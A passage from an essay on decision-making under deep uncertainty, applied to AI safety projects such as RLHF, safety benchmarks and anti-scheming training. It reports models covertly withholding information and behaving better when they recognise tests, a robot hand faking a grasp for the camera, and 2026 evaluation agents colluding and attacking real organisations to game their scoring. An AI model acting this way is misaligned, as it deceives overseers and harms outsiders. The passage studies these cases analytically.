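The donor has no ranking of the two charities, which is different from judging them exactly equal in value. If she judged them equal, making one slightly better would settle the choice. But suppose a manufacturer offers a longer-lasting net that adds 10 healthy years to the direct benefit at no extra cost. The advantage of the nets now runs from −930 to 1,070 healthy years, so she still prefers neither charity. The improvement would have to exceed 940 healthy years, more than 15 times the original benefit, before the nets were better under every function.

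The new nets are still better than the old ones under every function, so maximality excludes the old nets. The rule therefore excludes waste within a charity even when it doesn't settle the choice between charities. Real improvements are rarely this clear-cut, though, because 10 more years of healthy life would also have indirect effects.

### Stricter rules

Some philosophers prefer the liberal rule, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function. It gives the same answer as maximality when there are two options, but may exclude more when there are three. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one function and 0 under another, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. The liberal rule excludes C because it is not the best under either function, but maximality permits C because neither A nor B is better under both.

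A family planning charity would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish under any probability function that makes bednets look harmful because they increase the population. If every such worry about bednets has its own remedy, Make-A-Wish is never the best option, and the liberal rule excludes it from the donor's choices. Mogensen doubts that these remedies exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

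He defends maximality against the liberal rule with a well-known case from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If b is the probability of black, the first preference requires b to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. No single probability function supports both choices, so the liberal rule forbids the pair, while maximality allows it. The case favours maximality if such caution about unknown odds is rational, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

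Γ-maxmin ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the representor. It gives an answer whenever those lowest values differ, but Mogensen objects that it requires people to act as if the worst estimate were correct. The Hurwicz rule softens this by using a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that both rules ignore everything between the extremes. They also object that maximality lets a single function block a preference for bednets even if the other 999 out of 1,000 favour them. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* is one attempt to give a more graded verdict.

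### Settling on one probability anyway

Many people respond that the donor should just make her best guess. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis's phrase "credal fragility" fits the view that the donor does have a credence, but one that further evidence could easily change. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome giving similar advice about climate policy, telling people to keep to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

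A best guess always produces an answer, but the guess may have to be extremely precise. In the bednet example, the two charities are equally good when p − q is −0.00006, so a donor who guesses −0.00005 should choose the nets and one who guesses −0.00007 should not. Nobody has evidence that could tell these guesses apart. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a policy that looks best on someone's best guess may be catastrophic in expectation on another that fits the evidence equally well.

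In an online discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a commenter considers a forecaster who gives a probability of 10 to 40 percent. The commenter thinks the forecaster should have combined the analysis into one figure, say 30 percent. Given only the range, the commenter would weigh the two ends equally and use 25 percent. The reply is that this is an objection to imprecise credences, not to maximality. The objection also assumes that equal weights are right, but reasons as different as overpopulation and innovation have no obvious midpoint. Using one number is a consistent policy, but it doesn't give the donor a reason to think she has chosen the better charity.

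### Money pumps

Another objection is that a person without a complete ranking can make a series of permitted trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose a donor holds a voucher for the longer-lasting nets. Maximality permits her to exchange it for a Make-A-Wish voucher, and then to exchange that for a voucher for ordinary nets. If she makes both trades, she ends up with something worse than what she started with under every function in her representor. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

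In the classic money pump, the victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she wants every trade enough to pay for it. The donor is free to make each trade but has no preference for doing so, and she can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans in advance. She could end up with the longer-lasting nets, the Make-A-Wish voucher or the ordinary nets. Maximality excludes the ordinary nets because the longer-lasting ones are better under every function. She may therefore make the first trade, but if she does, she must refuse the second.

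Adam Elga's version, which Mogensen discusses, involves two bets. Bet A pays $15 if H is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and costs $10 if it is false. Suppose a person's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits her to refuse each one. But accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. Mogensen points out that anyone who keeps maximality but calls the two refusals together irrational must deny that a series of individually rational choices is always rational as a whole. Planning ahead solves this case too, since accepting both is $5 better than refusing both under every probability function.

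One drawback of the solution is that a donor who has given up the longer-lasting nets has to refuse an exchange that another holder of a Make-A-Wish voucher could accept, even though the two differ only in their pasts. This seems tolerable, because people often have good reason to finish a plan as they intended when they started it, though some philosophers think that a rational person should consider only what is still ahead.

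Even if the objection succeeded, it would show only that the donor needs a complete ranking, not that the bednet charity should rank first. A donor who consistently ranked Make-A-Wish above bednets would be just as safe from money pumps.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Someone who knew every consequence of the two donations could say which was better, or that they were exactly equally good. If people should defer to what they would prefer with better information, the donor's lack of a preference may look like a mistake.

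But she doesn't know which charity her better-informed self would prefer, so deference helps only when every possible discovery would lead her to the same preference. Mogensen mentions a principle of this kind, called restricted conglomerability, which says that anyone who would prefer A on learning that H is true, and also on learning that H is false, must prefer A now. Maximality satisfies this principle because, under each probability function, A's overall advantage is an average of its advantage if H is true and its advantage if H is false, both of which are positive. Brian Weatherson showed that Γ-maxmin violates the principle.

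Maximality does conflict with a different form of deference, as shown by a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a fair coin toss determined which of two sealed envelopes holds a bednet voucher and which holds a Make-A-Wish voucher, and the left envelope also contains a bonus worth 10 healthy years. Before looking, the donor should take the left envelope, because it is better by 10 years on average under every function. If she looks, she will find that the left envelope holds either bednets plus the bonus or Make-A-Wish plus the bonus, with the other voucher on the right, and she has no preference in either case. So before looking she prefers the left envelope, even though she knows she would lose this preference if she opened them.

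This is awkward, but it is not obviously irrational. The coin made each envelope equally likely to hold either voucher, so she could ignore the vouchers and choose by the bonus. Looking inside removes that symmetry without telling her which charity does more good. Her later lack of preference comes from cluelessness about the charities, and it gives her no reason to turn down the bonus while the envelopes are closed.

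Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a further argument against imprecise credences, which goes back to L. J. Savage. Suppose exactly one credence in H is the right response to the donor's evidence, but she doesn't know which. If she gives a probability of one half to each of 0.2 and 0.6 being right, and defers to whichever is right, her own credence should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is precise. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that no single credence function is right, because the correct response to poor evidence is the whole set. The donor may also be unable to give exact weights to the candidates. If the weight on 0.6 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, her credence in H still runs from 0.3 to 0.5.

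### Testing plans against simulated futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), policy analysts at the American research institute RAND, developed a practical method called robust decision making. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different events are or how to value the results. The method starts with candidate plans and uses a computer to look for futures in which those plans fail.

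Their main example is sustainable development in the twenty-first century, specifically what governments should do now to let the economy grow without ruining the environment. Two quantities matter especially: the rate of economic growth and the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls, which they call the decoupling rate. They adapted a simulation called Wonderland to generate possible futures and scored each future on four measures. Two measures cover the rich countries of the North and two cover the whole world. In each pair, one measure gives extra weight to the environment.

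Lempert and colleagues first compared 16 fixed policies, each of which changes the decoupling rate by a set amount. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, raises the rate by one percentage point a year. They calculated its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available policy, in 121 combinations of growth and decoupling. Judged by human development in the North, it did almost as well as the best policy in nearly all of them.

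They then searched for futures in which Slight Speed-Up would fail. It did badly in many once they counted the environment or the poorer countries of the South, and every other fixed policy did badly in at least some. They therefore designed adaptive policies that set milestones for later decision-makers. These did better than any fixed policy, but a more aggressive search found futures in which they failed too. The next revision, Safety Valve, added another layer of adaptation and did well in nearly all futures, though the search still found a few in which it did badly.

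Lempert and colleagues brought in probabilities only at this point. They asked how likely someone would have to think the bad futures were before another policy became the better bet, rather than estimating that likelihood themselves. Suppose Safety Valve had a regret of 1 in ordinary futures and 50 in bad ones, while a rival policy had regrets of 5 and 10. The rival would have the lower expected regret only if the probability of a bad future exceeded 1/11, or about 9 percent. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 9 percent.

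"Robust" here means having small regret in a wide range of futures, which is less demanding than being better than the alternative in all of them. The result also depends on which futures the simulation can produce. Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include some impossible futures than to leave out a possible one that matters, and they expect people to add new futures and plans as the work proceeds. The simulation stops after a century and counts only what its four measures cover. It can show which environmental policy is least likely to disappoint people in 2100, but it does not cover the later effects that trouble Greaves and Mogensen.

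### Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing

Analysts can use several rules to compare options once they have a set of scenarios. Let v(a, s) be the value of option a in scenario s.

- **Maximin:** choose the option whose worst result is best, so that min_s v(a, s) is as large as possible.
- **Minimax regret:** choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of a in s is r(a, s) = max_b v(b, s) − v(a, s), where b ranges over all the options, and the rule makes max_s r(a, s) as small as possible.
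- **Robust satisficing:** choose the option that reaches a set standard t in the widest range of scenarios, so that μ({s : v(a, s) ≥ t}) is as large as possible. Here μ measures the size of a set of scenarios.

None of these formulas contains an explicit probability. Each has a version for imprecise credences, in which probability functions replace scenarios and expected values replace results. Maximin, for example, becomes Γ-maxmin.

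Lempert and colleagues sometimes use relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the best available result, so falling $100 short counts for more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. They also note several faults that Savage found in minimax regret. For example, it can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters, and members of a group can manipulate it by lying about which futures they take seriously.

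*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing as an alternative to maximising expected value. With this rule, people decide what would be good enough, then pick the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. This avoids the extreme pessimism of maximin, but somebody has to choose the standard and decide what counts as a wide set.

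The measure μ may reintroduce probabilities. Suppose a planner lists three scenarios: peace, a land war and a naval war. A plan that works only in peace is satisfactory in one of three. If she lists the two wars as one scenario, it is satisfactory in one of two. Counting scenarios equally has the same effect as giving them equal probabilities and scoring each result as 1 if satisfactory and 0 if not. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is hard to avoid when the rule counts scenarios, since exactly one scenario will come true. They see more hope for the version that counts probability functions, because if no function in the representor is uniquely correct, measuring on how many functions a plan is satisfactory need not mean estimating the probability that the plan is right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, and planners often speak of "unknown" probabilities, as if there were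 a correct one to find.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why planners should count the cases in which a plan is good enough rather than the cases in which it is best. They compare the two methods to voting systems. Suppose a carbon tax is the best policy under 40 percent of the functions and a mixture of taxes and subsidies is best under 60 percent. Planners who count the cases in which each policy is best will choose the mixture. But if they divide the mixture into a version with generous subsidies and a version with smaller ones, each best under 30 percent, they will choose the tax, although nothing about the tax or the climate has changed. Counting the cases in which a policy is good enough avoids this problem, because both versions can be good enough under the same function.

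This works only if the standard is fixed. Many planners define "good enough" as having low regret, and regret depends on which other options are available. A plan worth 70 has a regret of 5 if the best alternative is worth 75, but 30 if someone proposes a plan worth 100. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold, especially when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it, even though every option would then have zero regret.

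### A standard of rationality or a useful procedure

Moral philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which people can follow to decide what to do. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, raises the question of whether robust decision making defines what a rational choice is or only helps people make good choices. Its example is planners who compare flood walls, learn from the results and design new ones.

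Lempert and his co-workers have described their method as a way to frame problems and have said that its benefits need empirical testing, which suggests that the method is a procedure. Mogensen and Thorstad see a difficulty with that reading. People should trust a procedure because it has worked, but these methods date from around 2000 and are meant to improve results over many decades, so nobody can yet observe those results. If anyone knew which procedures succeed over the long run, the uncertainty would not be so deep. There is evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't show that robust satisficing does better than the other alternatives.

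They conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must come mainly from intuitions about rational choice, although they leave room for indirect empirical support. The intuition they find most plausible is that it is unwise to choose a policy that looks best on one guess and terrible on many others. But this doesn't establish robust satisficing in particular, because other ways of counting approval might fit the same intuition without a threshold. They think the rule deserves further study.

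### Heuristics for ordinary decisions

Thorstad and Mogensen had earlier defended simpler methods for everyday choices in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020). They start from the fact that even a mundane decision may greatly affect the distant future, and they identify two problems this creates. A person who can't compare the total consequences of her options may be unable to decide at all, which they call decision paralysis. And if she has to consider all those consequences before she acts, deciding becomes too demanding.

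Thorstad and Mogensen's solution depends on the difference between substantive rationality, which concerns the choice a person makes, and procedural rationality, which concerns how she makes it. A heuristic is a simple procedure that ignores some of the relevant information. Someone with two job offers might compare them on pay, travel time, interest and job security, and take the one that is better on more of these. She has ignored nearly all the effects of her choice, including who is later born. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that clueless people can often be rational in following procedures like this.

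This is a good answer to paralysis, but it is less clear why a heuristic should lead to better consequences overall. The online post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* objects that success on a local scale may not carry over to the long term, and raises the same objection to Karnofsky's trust in common-sense morality. A person choosing a job can find out within a year whether her method led to work she likes, which may be all she wanted from it. The donor wants to know which charity does more good in total, and she never finds out whether her method picked the right one.

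## AI safety work whose overall effect came into dispute, 2014 to 2026

People who work on AI safety are in much the same position as the donor choosing between two charities. But several of their projects have had large effects within a few years, some of them unwelcome. Critics have argued that work meant to make AI safer sped up its development, hid its faults or did damage directly.

When such a project once looked clearly good and now looks harmful, the reversal suggests that a researcher's other confident judgments could be wrong too. For example, she might put the project's value between 5 and 15 units, then learn something new and put it between −15 and −5. If her range instead went from between −20 and 40 to between −30 and 10, she would have become more pessimistic, but she would never have known whether the project was good or harmful.

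### Early warnings about advanced AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about this for years. Both hoped that people would learn to control such machines before anyone could build them. The warnings succeeded at least in drawing money and researchers to the problem. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial in January 2015, and the leading AI companies now have teams working on alignment.

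The warnings also attracted people who wanted to build advanced AI. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book in early 2015 and founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly because he was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

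This evidence shows that the warnings influenced the founders, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Neural networks had beaten older methods of image recognition by a wide margin in 2012, and large technology companies were hiring the people responsible before Bostrom's book came out. Altman may also not have been entirely serious, since he was writing about a prominent critic of his own company.

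It was probably uncertain from the start whether early public warnings would do more good than harm, so they may not be an example of an action that seemed robustly good and turned out otherwise. Informed people may never have thought them robustly good, and most of those involved might have estimated a range of effects that comfortably included harm. Bostrom's worry about the computer science mailing list and Tomasik's about spreading information, both voiced by 2014, fit this view. But neither was discussing public warnings, and hindsight makes it easy to credit people with doubts they did not express.

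### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a few weeks after ChatGPT had made the method famous.

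Christiano had never thought RLHF would be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model that behaves well until it can seize control may then act too fast for anyone to stop it. He wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they took no interest in its deeper difficulties. A working version of RLHF would show that it was practical. It would also let researchers observe failures they had only argued about and supply parts for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

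Critics of RLHF mainly argue that it brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that safety researchers cause only a small part of total progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed things up. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He added that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, then scaled it up more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He also thought most useful safety work would happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so extra time then would be worth more than extra time earlier.

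A commenter could not understand how anyone could say this just after the success of ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The commenter thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the earlier model it was based on, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. It was also not obvious to the commenter that somebody else would have done the same, since no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

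Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its being free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training a model to imitate good dialogues. He also thought people would have realized what models could do before long, probably when GPT-4 came out.

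The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that successful products accounted for about half of this variation. By these guesses, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that amount. Christiano accepted $10 billion once he saw how broadly the commenter defined investment, because it was only 2 to 5 percent of the total. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter thought the money would go to unusually dangerous research and put the delay nearer 8 to 16 weeks.

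Those estimates are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's view implies much less.

Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released early in 2023, seemed to offer a test of how much RLHF mattered commercially. Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Christiano's side pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it poorly. Christiano had also seen only modest differences on similar tasks between two OpenAI models released in 2022, the later of which was the only one to use full reinforcement learning. But average performance on ordinary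 tasks is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when people deliberately provoke it, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product. It therefore remains unclear from this evidence how much RLHF mattered commercially.

Another critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. But developing a method earlier can matter even if someone else would have developed it eventually, and any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

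The safety benefit of RLHF research is hard to compare with the harm from speeding up AI. If each week of lost preparation raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, a speed-up of half a week raises it by 0.005 points and one of 16 weeks raises it by 0.16. RLHF research was then good if its contribution to safety lowered the risk by more than the correct figure, but nobody has measured that contribution. The results of Anthony DiGiovanni's model of an AI safety intervention also depend on uncertainty about both the benefit and the harm.

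RLHF may also hide problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad to its human judges, while bad behavior they don't notice may continue. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that the method rewards claims people find convincing and palatable, whether or not they are true, and evidence that larger models trained this way are more likely to flatter their users. In one of Christiano's own early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera.

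Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the faults, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He thought that companies without RLHF would have tried many cruder fixes before looking for deeper solutions. He conceded that if the whole approach could never work, most of its benefits would be unreal. He also said it was a completely open question how likely models are to become deceptive despite simple countermeasures.

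Christiano considered two other criticisms stronger. The first was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, because most of the methods meant to build on it did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting at about a hundredth of the model size they turned out to need. The second, which he thought was the best argument for a negative effect, was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

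Both before and after ChatGPT's release, knowledgeable people disagreed about whether work on RLHF did more good than harm. By then, the commenter who mentioned the $10 billion had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, and others had disagreed. ChatGPT made the critics' case more persuasive, but Christiano still tentatively expected further work on RLHF to do more good than harm.

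### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Christiano didn't think that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure. A benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models, might seem to provide this proof. If models score better on a safety benchmark every year, they appear to be getting safer, and companies have a reason to compete on safety.

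In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues checked whether safety benchmark scores measure anything separate from general ability. They combined each of many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

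The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Capability therefore accounts for roughly 64 percent (0.8 squared) of the variation in the rankings. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventure games, the correlation was about −0.5, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present an improvement in capability as progress on safety, and they recommend benchmarks that models cannot do better on merely by becoming more capable.

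A model that knows more may also be more truthful, so TruthfulQA may still measure something worth having. But companies were going to make their models more knowledgeable anyway, so a researcher who raises the score in the same way has added little safety and perhaps some capability. These correlations don't establish that this happened in any given project, because they compare finished models and don't show why one scores better than another.

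The possible harm comes mostly from how people use the scores. A regulator who takes a rising score as evidence of safety may permit something dangerous, but the score does no harm if the regulator knows what the test measures. Ren and colleagues gave a reason to expect less benefit from several benchmarks, but did not show that building them made the world worse. The likely value of these benchmarks fell toward zero, and it became doubtful whether they did more good than harm.

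### Training models not to scheme

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a more direct approach, described in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They focused on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Covert actions are easier to test for than scheming itself, and a scheming model would need to take them. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and tested them in more than 180 artificial situations.

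Covert actions fell from 13 percent of o3's test runs to 0.4 percent, and from 8.7 percent of o4-mini's to 0.3 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, and they did so more often after the training. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the models had partly learned to recognise tests.

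Suppose a model recognises a share s of the tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly at a rate u in the rest. Researchers will then observe a rate of (1 − s) × u. If s is 50 percent, an observed rate of 0.4 percent means that u is 0.8 percent, so the training has worked well. If s is 97 percent, u is about 13 percent, the same as o3's rate before the training. That extreme is unlikely, since the original rate would also have been higher than it looked if the untrained model recognised some tests. But researchers cannot read s directly from a model's reasoning, because the model may not write down everything it has noticed.

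OpenAI and Apollo had warned that trying to train scheming out of a model could teach it to scheme more carefully, so it was openly in doubt from the beginning whether the training would help or do harm. It would be very valuable if it made models honest, but harmful if it only made them harder to catch, because developers would lose a warning they would otherwise have had. The results favour the first possibility but don't settle the matter.

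Even real safety improvements can lead people to take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* explains that riskier use can offset some or all of the benefits of safety work, or even outweigh them. Suppose each use of a model for a dangerous task has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident, and a company allows 10 uses, for an expected 0.2 accidents. If safety training halves the chance to 1 percent, the expected number falls to 0.1 if the company still allows 10 uses, but returns to 0.2 if it allows 20 and rises to 0.3 if it allows 30. The company may benefit from the extra uses, but outsiders who share the risk may not.

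### Tests that harmed outsiders

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems. They do this so they can add protections, or hold a model back, before criminals get access to it. In 2026 some of these tests led to attacks on real organisations.

OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents, AI models acting with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

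Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. It disclosed another incident in September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused part of its training, and calls to slow AI development became more common.

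Nobody disputes that harm occurred in these cases, but whether the tests were bad overall depends on the alternative. They were clearly worse than the same tests in properly sealed systems, because outsiders suffered and the developers learned little about the models' skill at breaking in that they could not have learned from sealed tests. It is less clear whether they were worse than no tests at all, since the models would have had the same abilities and their developers might have discovered them only after release. The incidents also showed that agents would cooperate without permission, which may lead to better precautions. These cases are stronger evidence that such tests need better containment than that testing dangerous abilities does more harm than good.

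### How few goals in AI governance looked robustly good

Funders have had similar trouble telling which work would help in AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, began making grants in this field around 2015. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser explained why it was hard to find "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the results of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might move development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might increase economic growth and so make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, but it would leave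 less time to prepare.

Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty" and points out that it makes a grant much less attractive. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving almost nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If there is also a 30 percent chance of 100 units of harm, leaving a 30 percent chance of no effect, the expected value falls to 10 units, or one for every $100,000. A funder with better uses for the money will turn the grant down even though its expected value remains positive.

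Open Philanthropy paid largely for research into which goals were worth pursuing, and for training and advising people who might use the answers later. It also supported a few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for checking that an advanced system is safe. The research, training and advice are close to the capacity building that Bostrom and Tomasik recommended, and carry the same risk of making people better at doing harm.

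In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They agreed very little about which goals were good on balance, and did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of existential catastrophe. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years before. He advised newcomers to acquire skills and credibility that would be useful in many futures, and warned that research meant to settle the strategic questions, including his own, had so far achieved little.

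By 2023 he was ready to be more specific. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, suggested that the United States should, among other things:

- track advanced computer chips and license large collections of them
- license the development of the most capable models and require independent safety tests
- require companies to report certain AI incidents
- make it possible to shut down large computing centres quickly

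He thought each idea would reduce existential risk in expectation, but that any of them could turn out to be harmful after more analysis or once a government implemented it. Even funding alignment research could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control if the government did not carefully specify which research it wanted. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that controls built into chips would amount to surveillance of everyone's computers and drive activity underground.

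Muehlhauser reversed his view of subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, largely because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner, though he had weakly favoured them the year before. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. Friederich warned about this kind of reversal in best guesses about complex cases.

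Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, tried to find out how widely people agreed. In October and November 2022, it wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*). It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they favoured, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI. It put the results in a separate folder with rules about sharing them.

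Such a survey can help a funder looking for safe choices by identifying goals that almost nobody considers harmful. But more than half of those invited did not answer, and the rest replied before ChatGPT changed the politics of AI. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the respondents have read the same arguments and overlooked the same possibilities.

### Whether safety work could increase extreme suffering

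Most people judge AI safety work by whether it prevents human extinction or loss of control. Some worry more about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In their view, even preventing extinction may do more harm than good.

MichaelStJules (2021) pointed out in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* that an AI that wiped out humanity might have no interest in conscious beings, in which case the future might contain very little suffering. If safety work prevents human extinction, humanity or an AI that shares some of its values may spread conscious life widely, and some of that life could suffer terribly. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* likewise concludes that alignment work arguably raises some s-risks while lowering others, depending on what would happen without it.

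A commenter called steve2152, who said he had a conflict of interest, answered by comparing AI developers to people throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that wants what people want. The rest of the board represents AIs whose aims resemble human ones but are wrong in some way. Some of these are disastrous, because an AI needs some concept of suffering before it can aim to produce it. A throw that misses the board completely, such as an AI that wants only to make paperclips, scores zero.

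Suppose a bullseye is worth 100, any other hit on the board is worth −50, and a miss is worth 0. If 80 percent of throws miss the board, 15 percent hit its outer part and 5 percent hit the bullseye, the average is −2.5. Better aim might change these figures to 40, 50 and 10 percent, lowering the average to −15. But if every throw hits the board, increasing the share of bullseyes from 30 to 50 percent raises the average from −5 to 25. The commenter thought that developers would hit the board by default, because everybody wants an AI that does roughly what they intend, and that safety research would therefore help.

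MichaelStJules was not convinced that developers would always produce an AI with even roughly human values, or that bringing its values closer to human ones would help if they did. An AI with more human values might create more conscious beings, and other AIs might threaten those beings to influence it. A small error could also turn an instruction to minimise something into one to maximise it. Another participant pointed to "hyperexistential separation", the idea of designing an AI so that its goals are not close to the very worst outcomes. On that view, research that teaches AI the full range of human values could be risky, because the AI would also learn what people most want to avoid.

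The dart thrower replied that safety research includes asking whether anyone should attempt to give an AI all human values. He imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated board game, one of which spends an hour studying the rules while the other throws them away and watches television. The first team's plans could be wrong, but he would still bet on that team. The analogy supports preparation when both sides agree on what counts as winning, but it is less helpful when people disagree about whether survival with a high risk of suffering is better than extinction.

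Muehlhauser wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he mostly funded the development of knowledge and talent. steve2152 attributed this to the difficulties of governance and thought technical research was safer. The history of RLHF suggests that technical work can have uncertain effects too, although an analysis of one kind of failure is much less likely than a new training method to make AI more profitable.

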